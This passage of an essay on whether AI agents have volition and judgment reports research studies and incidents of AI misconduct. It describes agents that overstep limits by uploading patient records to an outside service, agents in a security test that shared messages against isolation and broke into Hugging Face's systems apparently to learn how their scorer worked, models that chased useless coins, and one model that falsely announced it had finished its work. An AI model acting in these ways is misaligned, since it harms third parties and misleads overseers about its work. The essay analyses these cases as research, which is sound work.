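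The difference would show up in how the agent dealt with its own dispositions. An unwilling addict takes another route home to avoid the dealer. An agent would be doing something similar if it noticed that it often declares work finished too early and, unprompted, wrote itself a rule against doing so. A model's statement that it endorses its values is weaker evidence, since the training that produced the values may also have produced the statement. Experiments on whether models hold to preferences of their own can provide relevant evidence, but nothing in how an agent works guarantees that it meets Frankfurt's condition.

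### Commitments that last

Michael Bratman's account covers the other half of the definition, setting oneself to pursue an end. He held that an intention is more than a strong desire. An agent weighs desires against each other, whereas an intention, as *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) summarises his view, settles what the agent will do, resists reconsideration and constrains further planning. While the accountant only wants a week in Lisbon in June, that desire competes with her wish for new windows. Once she intends to go, she stops comparing the two, looks up flights and turns down a meeting that falls in the same week.

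The argument for treating intentions separately starts from people's limited time to think. Someone who reconsidered every decision each morning would never finish anything that took two days. *Proactive AI* (2026) calls plans partial commitments, and they save people from having to decide everything again. People also have to be able to abandon plans. Cohen and Levesque formalized the idea for AI research, defining an intention as a goal that an agent keeps until it believes that the goal has been achieved, is impossible to achieve, or is no longer relevant.

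*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this to AI agents and treats agency as a matter of degree. A system becomes more agentic when its commitments persist over time, guide its choices and change in response to feedback. Within a single session, the ledger agent did quite well by this measure. It settled on a tolerance of five cents and did not reconsider it at every later step, and it revised its script when the first run left 41 entries unmatched.

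Far less persists between sessions. A session does not ordinarily change the model's internal numbers, so the next night's run begins with the same model and a new prompt. Only saved material carries over, such as the scheduled instruction, the ledgers and any notes the agent wrote. Suppose the agent writes on Monday, "Replace the conversion table by the end of the month; ask head office for the new rates." On Tuesday the harness includes the note in the prompt, and the new run asks for the rates. People keep diaries for much the same reason, so being stored in a file does not by itself disqualify the commitment.

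Persistence alone is not enough for volition, though. The accountant's monthly schedule persists, but its timer cannot drop a goal that is no longer relevant. Bratman also counted personal policies as intentions. These are meant to govern recurring situations indefinitely, and the schedule carries out one of the accountant's policies.

The agent's own note is a harder case. Suppose the branch manager opens the notes file on Monday evening and changes the line to "Leave the conversion table alone." Tuesday's run may well treat this as Monday's decision. A forged diary entry could fool the accountant too, but she would have a fair chance of noticing, because she remembers making the decision and her reasons for it. The agent may have only the note. If it had also saved its reasons, a later run could have noticed that the altered line did not fit them.

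Engineers can therefore bring agents closer to Bratman's condition, and some are trying. *Proactive AI* proposes that a conversational system should represent both the messages it plans to send later and the events that should prompt it to reconsider them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests that a memory preserved across updates could give an agent continuity over time. Updates raise a difficulty that diaries do not, because a new model installed on Wednesday would still have the note about the conversion table but might lack the dispositions that made the note worth writing.

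### Choosing between alternatives

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative courses of action. It must also control what it does, in the sense that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to how it acts.

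List defends these conditions mainly by arguing that they match distinctions people already draw. A judge treats a planned crime differently from harm that a sleepwalker causes, without asking whether the criminal controlled everything that formed his character. To determine whether an AI system meets the conditions, List uses Daniel Dennett's method of asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them.

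The condition about alternatives seems to rule out any deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a thousand different detailed states of the computer all fit the description "the agent has 41 unmatched entries and wants to explain them". In 700 of those states the agent goes on to read the entries, and in the other 300 it asks the accountant about them. Each detailed state allows only one next step, but the description in terms of goals allows two. A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes when described coarsely enough, so having alternatives in this sense is not sufficient for choice, and List does not claim that it is. The coin fails the other conditions, because nobody explains how a coin lands by citing its goals.

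Control requires that the ledger agent would not have opened the entries without the goal of explaining them, and that it would have opened them in similar circumstances with that goal. The agent probably meets both conditions.

A chess computer does not qualify, in List's view, because one can explain it just as well, and more simply, as a device that maps each position to a move. An agent built on a large language model is different, since explaining its behaviour in terms of billions of internal numbers is hardly practical. How much this proves depends on how strongly the explanation must rely on describing the agent as making choices. List's first version, from late 2024, required that description to be "explanatorily indispensable", while the final version, from August 2025, requires only good explanatory reasons for it. By the stricter standard, an agent could lose its free will without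 changing at all, because researchers had found a better way to analyse neural networks. List could reply that a successful explanation is evidence of a real capacity but does not constitute it, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, but List does not think this matters much. A hibernating animal is no less an agent when it wakes, and a drone that patrols a coastline for months can respond to threats that nobody defined in advance.

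Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, applied the same conditions to particular systems in 2025. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports his conclusion that two agents built on language models meet all of them, and that the result carries over to similar agents in general use. One of the two, a killer drone called Spitenik, is fictional. It can illustrate the argument but adds no evidence, since its inventor decides how it behaves. The other, Voyager, is a real agent that plays the video game Minecraft with a standing goal to discover and accomplish as much as possible and become the world's best player. The language model GPT-4 turns this into smaller goals, and the program saves instructions that worked in a growing library of skills, which it can then use to make more complicated things. Nobody lists the steps for it, and it would be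 strange to explain its play without mentioning goals. Martela says Voyager has functional free will.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects to List's framework. It cites a 2015 study in which people attributed free will to robots only when they presumed that the robots were conscious. This is awkward for List, who claims support from the way people ordinarily distinguish free actions from others. However, the study shows how people use the words, not what robots lack. The critique also draws on Robert Kane's origination problem of how an agent can be the true source of its own will, which List deliberately leaves out.

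This limits what a favourable verdict from List or Martela can show about volition. Voyager makes all its choices under an overall goal that people wrote. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier suggests reserving "agent" for something that things can be "up to". In the ledger example, it was up to the agent whether to draft a conversion table, but not whether the firm's books ought to be in order.

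### Ends that matter to the one who has them

Many people doubt that AI systems have a will without having causes or commitments in mind. O'Reilly's *Intelligence and Comprehension*, which dates from the time of Google's early language model Gopher, gives a popular form of this doubt: an AI can beat a chess champion but "can't decide that it wants to play". The essay connects volition with the ability to refuse, as a child can when someone says "sit". Its examples are dated, since present models refuse some requests and scheduled agents begin work unasked. But the suspicion that nothing is at stake for the program, whether it plays or not, remains current.

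On one view, only living things have ends of their own. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) call language-model agents "agentic", meaning that they seem to pursue goals autonomously. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably means only organisms. The distinction might matter because a bacterium that fails to find sugar often enough stops existing, so in a sense finding sugar is good for the bacterium itself, whatever any observer thinks. If the ledger agent fails, that is a problem for the accountant but not for the agent, because the same model will run just as well tomorrow.

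The argument is a strong objection to the view that a goal is just a target state, but it conflates the danger of ceasing to exist with the making of one's own parts. Suppose that a company sets up an agent that must earn the money for its own computing and stops for good if it runs out. That agent has something to lose. If the argument depends on the danger, engineers can build that danger into an AI system. If it depends on self-production, its defender has to explain, without appealing to the danger, why making one's own parts should turn a target into something that matters.

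People also often pursue goals that have little to do with survival. The accountant would survive even if the books were a mess, and some people pursue goals that kill them. Someone who ties volition to survival can answer that such goals develop from the life of a being that already had something at stake. That may be how people came to care about things, but it does not show that caring can only begin that way.

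Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief, a desire or an end because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On their view, a system has an end if that end directs attention, settles conflicts and survives setbacks as a person's ends do. Gardner and Baulin would say that words like "goal" are only an interpretive gloss on mathematical operations. List replies that an accurate lower-level description does not make a higher-level one false, since the orderly firing of neurons does not show that a voter has no preferences. Functionalists can still set a strict standard for agency. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) deliberately avoids requiring life or consciousness, but still concludes that the language models of its day were not yet agents.

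Consciousness is the other candidate for what makes an end matter to an agent. One might argue that an agent that feels nothing cannot care whether the ledgers agree, and some theories of desire would support this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and that visiting aliens could convince us they had beliefs and desires while we remained unsure whether they were conscious. List treats free will as something others can establish from the outside, and consciousness as a separate matter.

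Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experience, and then give it one constant experience of a plain white field. Intuitively, this makes no difference to how well its life goes. They argue from this that wellbeing does not require consciousness. A defender of the consciousness requirement can accept the example and reply that the experience that matters is feeling something about one's ends, which a white field does not provide. No one knows whether present agents have any experience, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard the question as open, so even those who accept this account cannot answer with a plain "no".

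### Goals that others put there

A different argument is that the agent's goals come from other people, so whatever it pursues belongs to them. People at one company trained the model, people at another wrote the standing instructions, and the accountant typed the brief.

An agent's brief is like an instruction at work. An employee follows the instruction for ends of her own, such as paying the rent, while the agent follows its brief because training has disposed it to do what people ask. The training itself is like a person's upbringing, and if the agent has ends of its own, they are most likely among the dispositions it acquired there.

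People do not choose the ends they start with either. Evolution gave them hunger, fear and a liking for sugar. Parents and teachers gave the accountant her manners, and perhaps her dislike of books that do not agree, but people still regard that dislike as hers. As *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out, people are not even born with the second-order desires that Frankfurt thought so important. If an end belonged to whoever or whatever it came from, people would have no ends of their own, and the argument would no longer separate them from machines.

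Parents also shape their children on purpose, sometimes for selfish reasons. A farmer who brings up his son to love the farm, so that somebody will run it when he is old, may have wronged the boy, but the boy still loves the farm. So the argument is not repaired by pointing out that companies shape their models on purpose while evolution has no purposes. Companies also do not fully control what training produces.

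Continuing control is a better candidate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a marionette whose movements are as complex as a person's. They suggest that it has no beliefs or desires, because all its movements are explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about those very movements. They think corporations also fail this test, but List disagrees. An agent that carried out only commands someone had spelled out would come close to failing it. The nightly agent passes, because nobody was thinking about a conversion table when it began to draft one. Passing shows that the agent is not a puppet, but not that its objective is its own. A soldier who improvises to carry out an order also passes, although the objective is his general's.

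Kane's problem suggests a stricter condition, that the agent be the ultimate source of its own will. People may not meet that condition. List holds that no one can control everything that shaped their personality, and a critic who disagrees has to show how people do this before objecting that machines do not.

What is missing is the ability to examine a wish or value and reject it. If a hypnotist gives the accountant a sudden wish to hand over her savings, most people would say the wish is not hers, although her father's influence went just as deep and began before she could judge it. The difference is that she has since been able to examine what her father taught her. She could have compared it with other things she cares about and rejected it, as people do when they leave the religion they grew up in, and she would still have rejected it a year later. The hypnotist bypassed that ability.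 If she examined the wish a month later and decided that she did want to give the money away, it would start to look like hers.

The argument from implanted goals holds only if agents lack people's capacity to assess the goals they were given in light of other things they care about, and to change those goals lastingly. There is some reason to think that agents at least can't make lasting changes. A model can criticise a goal during a session and even decline to pursue it, but unless something saves the result, the next session starts from the same dispositions, and the company decides how further training will affect them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* adds another possible difference, that models act in accordance with norms but could not produce similar norms themselves. This is a claim about what models are able to do, so it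 might not hold for later ones.

With this repair, the argument no longer depends on where the goals came from. An agent that could revise its goals and keep to the revision would have a claim to them even though a company installed the first ones, and a person who had lost that ability would have a weaker claim than usual to hers. The table applies each condition to an agent like the one that works on the ledgers at night.

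| Account | Condition | Verdict on a present AI agent | Is the verdict disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A belief and a desire together cause the act | Plausibly met while the agent runs | Yes, by those who think desire requires feeling or a human psychology |
| Frankfurt | The agent wants a certain desire to be the one it acts on | Not established; a capable agent could be a wanton | Yes, since it is unclear what would count as such a want in an agent |
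| Bratman | Commitments persist, resist reconsideration and constrain later plans | Largely met within a session; between sessions, only as far as saved notes allow | Yes, over whether a saved note amounts to a commitment |
| List | Intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's acts | Met, according to Martela | Yes, by critics who also require consciousness or origination |
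| Life and stakes | The being maintains itself and can fail to survive | Not met | Hardly; the dispute is over whether the condition is needed |
| Consciousness | The end matters in the being's experience | Unknown | Yes, and so is the condition |
| Origin of goals | The ends did not come from others | Not met | Hardly, but people do not meet the condition either |
| Origin, as repaired | The being can assess the ends it received and change them lastingly | Doubtful, mainly because changes seldom outlast a session | Yes, and better memory could alter it |

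## Whether AI systems show goals of their own

Suppose someone asks the model behind the ledger agent whether it would prefer to receive a pet parrot or to see AI systems gain the legal right to own property. The question has nothing to do with ledgers, but if the model can answer only "A" or "B", it will normally pick one. If thousands of such picks are consistent with one another, the model may have preferences that nobody meant to give it, and those would be a natural place to look for goals of its own.

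### Choices between A and B

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put questions of this form to 23 models, using a list of 500 possible states of the world. A model's choices are consistent if they never form a cycle. For example, a model that prefers the parrot to the property rights, and the property rights to a sunny weekend, should prefer the parrot to the sunny weekend. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three states, because three two-way choices have eight possible outcomes and two of those are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

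Even a chooser with firm preferences wavers when two options are close, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for wavering. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and lets that number vary from one choice to the next. For an outcome x, the utility follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². The probability of picking x over y is then

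P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. If the means are one unit apart and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The chooser therefore takes x about 76% of the time. If the means are three units apart, it takes x 98% of the time. If they are one unit apart but both variances are 4, it takes x only 64% of the time.

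The fitting procedure uses only the As and Bs to find the means and variances that best reproduce them. Those numbers also predicted picks left out of the fitting, which is the real test, and did so more accurately for larger models. They also helped predict answers to some questions without an A or a B, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum if it could save only one. On questions like this, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

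Some of the fitted preferences are disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this rate from the model's comparisons of outcomes that involved different numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a utility curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b for each country, where N is the number of lives, and calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest gap in utility becomes a large ratio of lives. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in b gives a ratio of about ten to one, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

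Larger models also tended to give lower rankings than smaller models did to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This looks a little like a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense, but the evidence comes from the same sort of questionnaire as the parrot example, and Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

Coherent preferences are weaker evidence of goals than they may seem. A thermometer could rank 500 rooms by warmth without contradicting itself, though it has no goals. A model that had learned what people tend to say about parrots, property and death might also rank them consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect that shared training text is the cause. Preferences learned this way would still count as preferences,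 just as people's learned preferences do, but their origin makes it more important to test whether the ranking affects anything besides answers to a questionnaire.

### When the question changes

Models sometimes pick whichever option has a certain label. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to answer "A" whichever order they came in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. They interpret the habit as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick one option. As evidence, they show that the fitted utilities predict the remaining choices much better when the two orders are averaged.

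They also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long programming logs. These changes hardly affected the ranking for GPT-4o and its smaller version.

Others have found much less stability. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means, but the models' answers often shifted by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human answers. Studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. If a new wording moves every answer up by half a point, the old and new answers are still perfectly correlated, so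 a check based on correlations would miss the shift.

In their most damaging result, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked.

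The leaning may still have been real. A manager might insist that two groups of applicants are equally good and still pick from the same group whenever he has to choose. His choices would be better evidence of his preferences than his statement. Training may well have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny its preferences if asked outright. The forced choices could therefore be good evidence of bias, which would matter if an agent ever had to allocate ambulances.

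They are poor evidence of a goal, though. Someone who aimed to save Japanese lives rather than American ones would still choose to do so when a questionnaire offered a neutral option. GPT-4o did not, so its preference is closer to a tie-breaker.

### Prizes that do not motivate

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do too. They began by repeating the forced choices about religions, animals, countries and political policies with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported was replicated.

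Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays for an imaginary competition and told it that if its essay won, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model wrote two essays to the same brief, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two essays without knowing which outcome was tied to either. Zhou and Ackerman did the same with grant abstracts, translations from Chinese, and reports on technical failures, which gave 8,400 comparisons in all.

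The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. A larger gap in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The models produced no better work when it could save 1,000 human lives than they did in a competition with no prize.

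The judges could tell good work from bad, and the models could do better work when prompted to. When the prompt included an exhortation about how much the competition mattered, the piece beat the ordinary one 76.8% of the time. When the prompt called the model a "world-class" essayist or translator instead of a "skilled" one, the piece won 61.2% of the time.

Doing equally good work whatever the outcome may not mean that the models lack preferences. A good surgeon operates just as carefully on patients she dislikes, and training may have given the models a similar professionalism. That professionalism evidently has limits, because the same study found one kind of outcome that did affect the work. When success would fund something harmful, the piece won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no sponsor.

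Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in quality looks more like an effect of that training than the pursuit of a ranking of their own. The drop is arguably still the most agent-like result in the study, because nobody told the models to write badly.

The seven models did not include the most capable ones of the time, which were too expensive to test. Preferences may also affect conduct in ways other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. If the accountant asked the agent which charity the firm should support, its advice on this planning decision might lean towards what it prefers, even though it would reconcile the ledgers equally well for anyone.

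### Rooms, letters and coins

Biologists often test how much an animal cares about something by making it give something up to get it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted this method to three Claude models. They first asked each model, hundreds of times, what it would like to talk about. Then they built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters that the model could read and answer. The letters in the first room were about the model's stated interests, those in the second were coding problems, those in the third were repetitive chores, and those in the fourth criticised and belittled the model.

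Each model toured the rooms and could then go where it liked. In some sessions, entry began to cost coins after the fourth letter: 20 for the preferred room, 10 for coding or chores, and 2 for the hostile room. In others, entry earned coins and the amounts were reversed, with 20 for the hostile room and 2 for the preferred room. Each model had ten sessions under each arrangement. The table gives the average number of letters each model read per session in the preferred and hostile rooms.

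| Model | No coins | Preferred room costs most | Hostile room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 preferred, 2.0 hostile | 6.0 preferred, 4.0 hostile | 3.6 preferred, 3.3 hostile |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 preferred, 2.3 hostile | 3.8 preferred, 3.6 hostile | 2.5 preferred, 4.6 hostile |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No clear favourite (26% of letters in the preferred room) | 3.3 preferred, 2.8 hostile | 2.3 preferred, 5.8 hostile |

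The first column is the best evidence here that a model's behavior matches its stated interests. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had stated their interests in separate conversations, so their choice of those letters must have come from training rather than from something earlier in the session. Sonnet 3.7 also stated interests, but without coins it spent hardly more time on them than expected by chance.

The costs are weaker evidence than they seem. Each model received 200 free coins, enough to enter the most expensive room ten times, and a single entry would have let it read all 20 letters. An animal that crosses a cold pool to reach food has to endure the cold, but a model that paid 20 coins gave up nothing, because the coins had no other use. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend coins. Opus 4 also did the arithmetic badly, and sometimes behaved as if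 it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

The coins were just as useless when the rooms gave them out, but two of the models still abandoned their preferred letters to collect them. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the hostile room, collecting an average of about 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 in one session and had stopped reading letters by the end. Nobody had told the models to maximise coins. The most likely explanation is that training had taught them to treat any running total as a score to increase.

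Opus 4 responded less consistently. In one session it wrote that it had to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins", forbade itself to visit more rooms, and stayed in the hallway for nearly all of the remaining time. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, the model opposed its own tendency, and it mostly kept to the rule it had made. In the next session, in the same situation, it went in and out of the hostile room for coins and described this as being present for failure. One session out of ten is only anecdotal evidence, and the self-criticism was partly prompted, because the program invited the models to write in a diary every 30 seconds.

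Tagliabue and Dung also gave these three models and one other a 42-statement wellbeing questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. In some versions, the model had to put its answer in a block of code or add a flower symbol after every word. These changes generally altered the answers, although a person's sense of purpose should not depend on how they are asked to format a reply. Some patterns remained consistent.

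Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations that become abusive, which it described as part of its research on the models' welfare. This shows that the company thought the models' apparent preference for avoiding such conversations was worth taking seriously, but it doesn't establish that they have that preference.

### Left alone

Volition should be easiest to see when there is no assigned task. A person with a free afternoon might garden or learn Portuguese, and her choice shows something about her own goals. An AI agent never has quite this kind of free time, because the model produces nothing until the harness sends it a prompt, and every prompt suggests something to do.

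The opening questions in the rooms study illustrate the problem. When the prompt invited Opus 4 to talk about anything it wanted, it wrote most frequently about liminal spaces (places of transition, such as empty corridors) and often about sea life. When the prompt asked what it would *most* like to talk about, the most frequent themes were consciousness and understanding. A person's answers to these two questions might also differ, but they would probably have more in common.

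The sessions without coins came closer to leaving the models alone. The prompt told each model that it was an agent reading letters, but didn't tell it to read them. Opus 4 spent much of its time doing nothing in the hallway or a room, and wrote of "a need to pause and integrate these experiences". Sonnet 4 read quickly for about ten minutes, then often stopped and wrote a series of philosophical diary entries about a sense of completion. Sonnet 3.7 falsely announced that it had answered every letter, then waited.

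The setup could explain what looks like contemplation in the first two models and boredom in the third. The models got a diary prompt every 30 seconds, or about 40 in a 20-minute session, and many people prompted that often would also turn philosophical. The program kept only the last 100 actions in the prompt, so the number of letters in each room eventually dropped out, and a model without that number could easily announce by mistake that it was finished. But Opus 4 ran on the same program and seldom got stuck, so the models themselves must account for some of the difference.

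Sonnet 4 sometimes said it would visit another room and then kept reading where it was. These statements did not settle what it would do, so they were hardly intentions in Bratman's sense. Tagliabue and Dung leave open whether the model or their experimental design was at fault.

These sessions show that models have default tendencies when an instruction leaves nearly everything open, and that these tendencies differ from model to model. This is weaker than showing that models form goals of their own, since even a ball on an uneven floor tends to roll a certain way when nobody pushes it. Stronger evidence would be a model taking up a project in its free time, returning to it in later sessions, and putting up with some inconvenience to finish it.

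### Conduct nobody asked for

More alarming evidence comes from agents that have a task but do something else that nobody requested. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in realistic situations that contained no malicious request and no technical fault. In one, an agent summarises patient records for a hospital that is filling up after an accident. It has a tool for writing summaries and another for uploading files to an outside service. The risky response is to upload the records to that service to speed up the work. A language model judged each agent's actions, and people checked its judgments. Risky behaviour of this kind was common across the agents.

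Chen and colleagues call this misalignment "intrinsic" because they attribute it to the agent's own decision process, after excluding harm from malicious input, later training that corrupts a model, lack of ability, and faults in the surrounding system. But ordinary training or the task itself could still be the cause. The hospital agent leaks the records to help doctors who are in a hurry, and an overeager human assistant could do the same without any goal beyond the one the doctors gave her. The rates of risky behaviour also depended strongly on the persona the prompt gave the agent and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real, which would be odd if the behaviour came from a settled aim.

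The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved real systems, so critics can't say it was only a story to the model, as they can about an invented hospital. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of computer-security skills broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

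METR investigated and published its findings in August. The test was supposed to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent, on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had given the agents permission to pool their work this way or to enter another company's systems.

METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer decided whether an agent had succeeded, rather than to cheat by stealing the answers. This finding is tentative because investigators have to infer a motive from what agents did and wrote, and the reasoning a model writes down can leave out things that influenced it.

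### Three readings of the break-in

The mildest reading is that the agents went too far in pursuing a goal they had been given. They were asked to succeed at a test. Knowing how success was measured would help, and that information appeared to be on someone else's computers. On this reading, the agents were like a salesman who does something terrible, bribing a customer, to meet a quota his employer set.

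Another reading is that the agents had a disposition left over from training. If training rewards a model millions of times for satisfying some automatic check, the model may come to look for such a check in every task, even when doing so serves no goal anyone has set. The useless coins fit this pattern, although the models drawn to them were different ones, from another company.

The most dramatic reading is that the agents had a goal of their own, such as finding out what determines how people judge them, and used the test to pursue it.

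METR's finding about the motive is slight evidence against the simplest version of the mild reading, because agents that cared only about their marks could have looked for the answers directly. It doesn't rule that reading out, because knowing how a test is marked can also help an agent get good marks, and may be more reliable if the answers alone would not be enough.

To separate the readings, one would have to change the circumstances and see whether the behavior continues. Suppose the accountant's firm grades each night's reconciliation with a checking program, kept in a folder that the ledger agent is not allowed to open, and one night the agent opens it. The next night the accountant writes to the agent that the checker no longer counts because she will read the results herself. If the agent was pursuing the goal she gave it, it now has no reason to open the folder and should leave it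 alone. If it still opens the folder night after night, the behavior needs another explanation.

The same test would work better with no ledgers at all, because an agent that looks for a grader when it has no task to be graded on can hardly be doing so for the sake of the task. In the Hugging Face case, it would also help to run a single agent without the shared board. An agent that joined the attack may have got the goal from another agent's message, much as it would have got one from a user. If so, a few agents may have started the attack, and hundreds of others may have only taken it up as their assignment.

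Telling a leftover disposition from an end of the agent's own is harder, because any end a model has would probably also be a disposition left by training. Still, an end has to be more than a habit. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose two measures that help with this distinction, although they intend them for regulators and have not yet tested them. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy where necessary.

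If someone locks the checker's folder, an agent with only a habit should either give up or keep trying to open the folder the same way. An agent with a goal of its own should look for another way to get the information it would have found there, and should sometimes accept a worse result on its assigned work to do so. Persistence alone is not enough evidence, since an agent can be just as stubborn about a goal that somebody gave it. The test is informative only when the assigned goal no longer gives the agent any reason to continue.

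Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on some philosophers' accounts, one function of a desire is to direct attention. Someone who wants a house notices "for sale" signs on the way to work. An agent with a goal of its own should likewise notice anything relevant to that goal in files it is reading for another purpose, and bring it up later when it is useful. The goal would also have to hold up when the agent examined it, as the accountant's dislike of untidy books did, and reappear in other sessions with different wording. Both the survey answers and the hospital scenarios changed a good deal with the wording, which is a reason to expect that many apparent goals would fail this last test.

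An agent that recognises such a test might behave differently because of it, so Boddy and Joseph propose instead to find the activity inside the model that corresponds to rigidity or persistence, and then to turn it up or down. The second step matters more. Mazeika and colleagues could already predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, but Zhou and Ackerman's prize competition suggests that a model can rank outcomes without working any harder for the ones at the top. Finding a representation of the scorer inside an OpenAI agent would therefore prove little by itself. The mild reading would be hard to defend if turning that representation down made agents stop seeking out scorers in many unrelated tasks, while they went on pursuing the goals people gave them.

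## What judgment is, and the argument that machines lack it

An agent with no goals of its own might still judge well on someone else's behalf. The accountant would welcome an assistant who wanted nothing for himself but could tell which of 41 unmatched entries needed a phone call. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that no machine could make such judgments, however well it calculates. They mean different things by judgment, and some of their arguments apply to current systems much better than others do.

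### Rules for applying rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant described judgment as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Suppose the accountant's firm has the rule "Report every material discrepancy to a partner." She can understand the rule and still not know whether 29 differences of a few cents are material. The firm could add that a discrepancy is material if it suggests dishonesty, but she would then have to decide whether the missing cents do. A third rule could list the signs of dishonesty, but someone would still have to recognise those signs in a ledger. If applying a rule always required another rule, there would always be one more to apply first, and nobody could apply any of them.

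At some point, a person just has to see that a case fits a rule. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent, which people can practise but cannot learn as a set of instructions. He remarked that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them.

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguished determining judgment from reflecting judgment. In determining judgment, a person already has the concept and places the case under it, as the accountant does when she asks whether a difference is material. In reflecting judgment, she has only the case and must find a concept for it. Suppose some entries are always three cents short, and only on Fridays, and her manual has no heading for this. She might try "rounding", then "software fault", then "theft", to see which makes sense of the pattern, and most of what she does next will depend on the concept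 she chooses.

The regress argument is sound, but it is about explicit rules and applies to people as much as to machines. People can apply rules, so something in them must stop the regress without consulting a further rule. A computer's circuits also add two numbers without looking up how to add. The argument therefore shows at most that written instructions about what is material would never be enough, not that machines are unable to stop the regress.

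A trained network learns from a vast number of examples rather than depending on such a list, and Kant himself thought that examples sharpen judgment. The ledger agent also found a concept, since nobody gave it the heading "currency conversion" before it explained 29 of the entries that way.

A Kantian can reply that judging takes more than sorting cases correctly. A coin-counting machine separates dimes from quarters, but it doesn't take them to be dimes and quarters, so it cannot wonder whether it has made a mistake. This is a better objection than the regress, and Brian Cantwell Smith later developed a similar one.

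### Deciding and choosing

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a computer can decide but cannot choose. He described deciding as a calculation that a machine can carry out once someone has set the criteria, whereas choosing draws on values that a person has acquired by living.

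A family deciding whether an elderly father should move to a nursing home could use a program to rank the homes by cost, distance and staffing. But the family also has to weigh his wish to die in his own house, and having been ill, been children and lived in that house helps them understand it. Weizenbaum thought a machine's history would always differ so much from a human life that its intelligence would remain alien to human concerns.

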